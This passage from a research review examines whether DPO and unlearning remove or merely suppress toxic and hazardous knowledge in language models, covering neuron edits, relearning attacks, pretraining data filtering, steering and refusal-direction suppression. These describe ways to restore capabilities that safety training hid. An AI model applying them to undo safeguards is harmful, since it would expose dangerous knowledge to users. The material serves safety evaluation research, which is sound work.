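to the residual stream x. For each neuron, k determines what it responds to and v what it writes, while the function σ keeps the neuron almost silent when k · x is negative. To find the toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations and took the 128 neurons whose v was most similar to the classifier's direction. The top ones made swear words and insults more likely.

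DPO cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Yet it barely changed the weights. Every set of weights compared, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations that reach these neurons. Suppose a neuron has k = (1, 0) and the activation x is (0.5, 2). Then k · x is 0.5 and the neuron is active. If training shifts x to (−0.1, 2), k · x is −0.1 and the neuron writes almost nothing, even though k and v have not changed. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the toxic neurons without deleting them. As evidence, they directly edited a handful of neurons, with no further training, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

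Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, also found that the neurons' v vectors barely changed, but they dispute that DPO works mainly by quieting the toxic ones. They took four models from before DPO, set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO, and measured how far the toxicity score fell. They then did the same with all the neurons whose activity had moved against toxicity. The last column follows from the scores they report:

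| Model | Toxicity score before and after DPO | Share of the fall from 256 toxic neurons | Share from all neurons that moved against toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 to 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 to 0.191 | 17% | 117% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 to 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 to 0.245 | 2% | 94% |

The larger group makes up 52% to 58% of all neurons. Yang and colleagues selected these neurons for having moved in the right direction, so unsurprisingly they reproduce most of the effect together. Leaving out the neurons that moved the other way may also explain why two models ended up less toxic than DPO had made them. The small shares for the toxic neurons are more informative, because they show that the original explanation accounts for very little of what happened in Llama and Gemma.

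This result changes the account of how DPO suppresses toxicity, but it doesn't suggest that DPO removed it. The edit by Lee and colleagues shows that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text when they respond more strongly, but not that DPO worked by weakening their response. Those neurons mattered most in GPT-2, so a similar edit might have less effect in the other models. For model diffing, the result means that even a change with one clear purpose can be spread over half the neurons in a model.

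Researchers differ on how far such findings generalise. In 2025, Minder and colleagues wrote that there was still no conclusive evidence that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing capabilities. In 2026, Kassem and colleagues cited several of the same papers and said that a growing body of work had shown this. The four studies here fit the more cautious view better, because their largest models have 8 billion parameters and they deal with counting, plot twists, artificial tasks and toxic language. Toxic language is a particularly poor proxy for dangerous knowledge, since helping to build a weapon requires many separate facts, whereas a few words are enough to be offensive.

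### Relearning after unlearning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a relearning test for facts. An attacker retrains the model on some of the facts that unlearning targeted, then tests it on other targeted facts that can't be guessed from the first set. Suppose unlearning targets 100 unrelated facts and the attacker retrains on 80. If the other 20 were gone from the weights, nothing in the retraining data could bring them back. A model that never learned the facts would have to guess those 20, so the test doesn't need such a model as a control.

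For information learned in pretraining, this retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning, so most of the information must have remained in the weights. However, 88% of the accuracy is not the same as 88% of the facts, because guessing also contributes to accuracy. On a test with four options per question, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is a third of an original accuracy of 75%.

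Deeb and Roger also found that the robustness of unlearning depends on how the model learned the information. Researchers often test unlearning on facts they have just taught the model by fine-tuning, which may make it look more robust than it is for facts from pretraining. Similarly, a diffing method that correctly shows that unlearning removed a fact planted in a model organism might not work for knowledge that a model picked up from thousands of pretraining documents.

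Other evidence suggests that unlearning often suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. In the artificial models of Jain and colleagues (2024), unlearning produced the same kind of change as the other safety methods, a small addition to the weights that acts mainly on unsafe inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan partly restored an unlearned model's performance on hazardous topics by steering alone.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that evaluates thirteen unlearning methods for use in AI agents, notes that methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows. Deeb and Roger's experiment shows why that assumption is unsafe. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is running, for example by corrupting the input, editing activations or filtering the model's reasoning. According to *K-Bench*,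 these may suppress the output but leave the underlying representation intact. Anyone who has the weights could then recover the knowledge by running the model without the added step.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

A model that never had the knowledge provides a useful contrast. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data and reports that this builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, meaning safeguards that hold up against attempts to undo them, such as further training. This fits the definition of removal, because if the model never learned the material, retraining has nothing to revive and N_relearn should be close to N_fresh.

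A filtered model could also serve as the control in a relearning test. A developer could pretrain two copies of a model, one with the harmful text and one without, give both the same safety training, and then retrain both on the harmful topic. If the unfiltered model learned much faster, safety training had left part of the knowledge in place. The model trained without text about plot twists was a small-scale version of this control. For a large model, a second pretraining run would be very expensive, and outsiders couldn't do it for a commercial model because they don't have its training data.

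Filtering training data doesn't guarantee that a model lacks harmful knowledge. Some harmful text may slip through, and a capable model may work out part of what is missing from the text that remains. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies in the prompt.

Researchers would need a crosscoder to compare the internals of a filtered and an unfiltered model, because simple subtraction doesn't work across separate pretraining runs. Ideally, the crosscoder would reserve features for each model.

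### Steering the earlier model

To study whether a behaviour was possible before fine-tuning, researchers can steer the earlier model with a direction from the fine-tuned one.

Kassem and colleagues did this with directions from Delta-Crosscoder. In their tests on emergent misalignment, the main direction made the earlier models give misaligned answers that they didn't otherwise give. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the capability was present but normally inactive. In the Llama tests, though, the earlier model was already a finished chat model, so those results concern what narrow fine-tuning added and don't show what a base model can do before any post-training.

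The conclusion doesn't follow from steering alone, as the planted false facts show. Steering made earlier models endorse false claims about oven temperatures and about Kansas voters' views on abortion. The models had rejected both claims without steering and were very unlikely to have held them already.

If steering the earlier model along a direction produces the behaviour, this shows that the model can respond to that direction, but not that it could have produced the behaviour without steering. A failed attempt doesn't rule out the capability, because the direction could be wrong for that model or the steering too weak.

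Detailed answers under steering can be evidence that a capability was suppressed rather than removed. A steering direction is a single vector, the same for every prompt, so it could carry one message, such as the wrong oven temperature, but not the correct answers to a hundred unrelated questions. If steering with one vector led a model to answer all hundred correctly, the answers would have to come from the model's own weights.

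The misalignment results partly meet this standard. Steering the original model with a direction from a model trained on bad medical advice often produced risky financial advice or other harmful suggestions rather than bad medical advice, so the original model probably supplied much of the content. In the test on a preference for cats, steering made the original model talk more about animals in general on ordinary prompts, including dogs and dolphins, so it did not transfer the specific preference.

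To find out whether a chat model still has harmful knowledge, researchers would have to suppress its refusal direction and check whether its answers are correct, because a model that had lost the knowledge could still comply and make up an answer. If the answers were as accurate as those of a helpful-only version, safety training would have removed little or none of the knowledge tested.

### What a comparison adds to a relearning test

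A relearning test can show that a capability survived safety training, but not how the training suppressed it. Suppose a model regains a dangerous skill after 50 training steps and a control model needs 2,000. Safety training may have shifted activations away from the neurons involved, added a signal that marks requests as unsafe, or changed only the first few words of the answer. Comparing the base and chat models can suggest which of these to investigate. For example, a crosscoder might find features for the topic that both models share and a feature for refusing that only the chat model has.

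Researchers could test this hypothesis by repeating the comparison at several points during the retraining. If the refusal feature had been blocking the skill, it should become less active within the first few steps, while the topic features stay much as they were. If the topic features return only gradually, along with the model's score, safety training probably damaged the knowledge as well.

Comparing the two models' features cannot prove that a capability is gone, since the dictionary may have missed it. A failed relearning test isn't proof either, because better data or a different training method might succeed. But if the test was a serious attempt, its failure is stronger evidence than a missing feature, because it had a real chance of exposing the capability.
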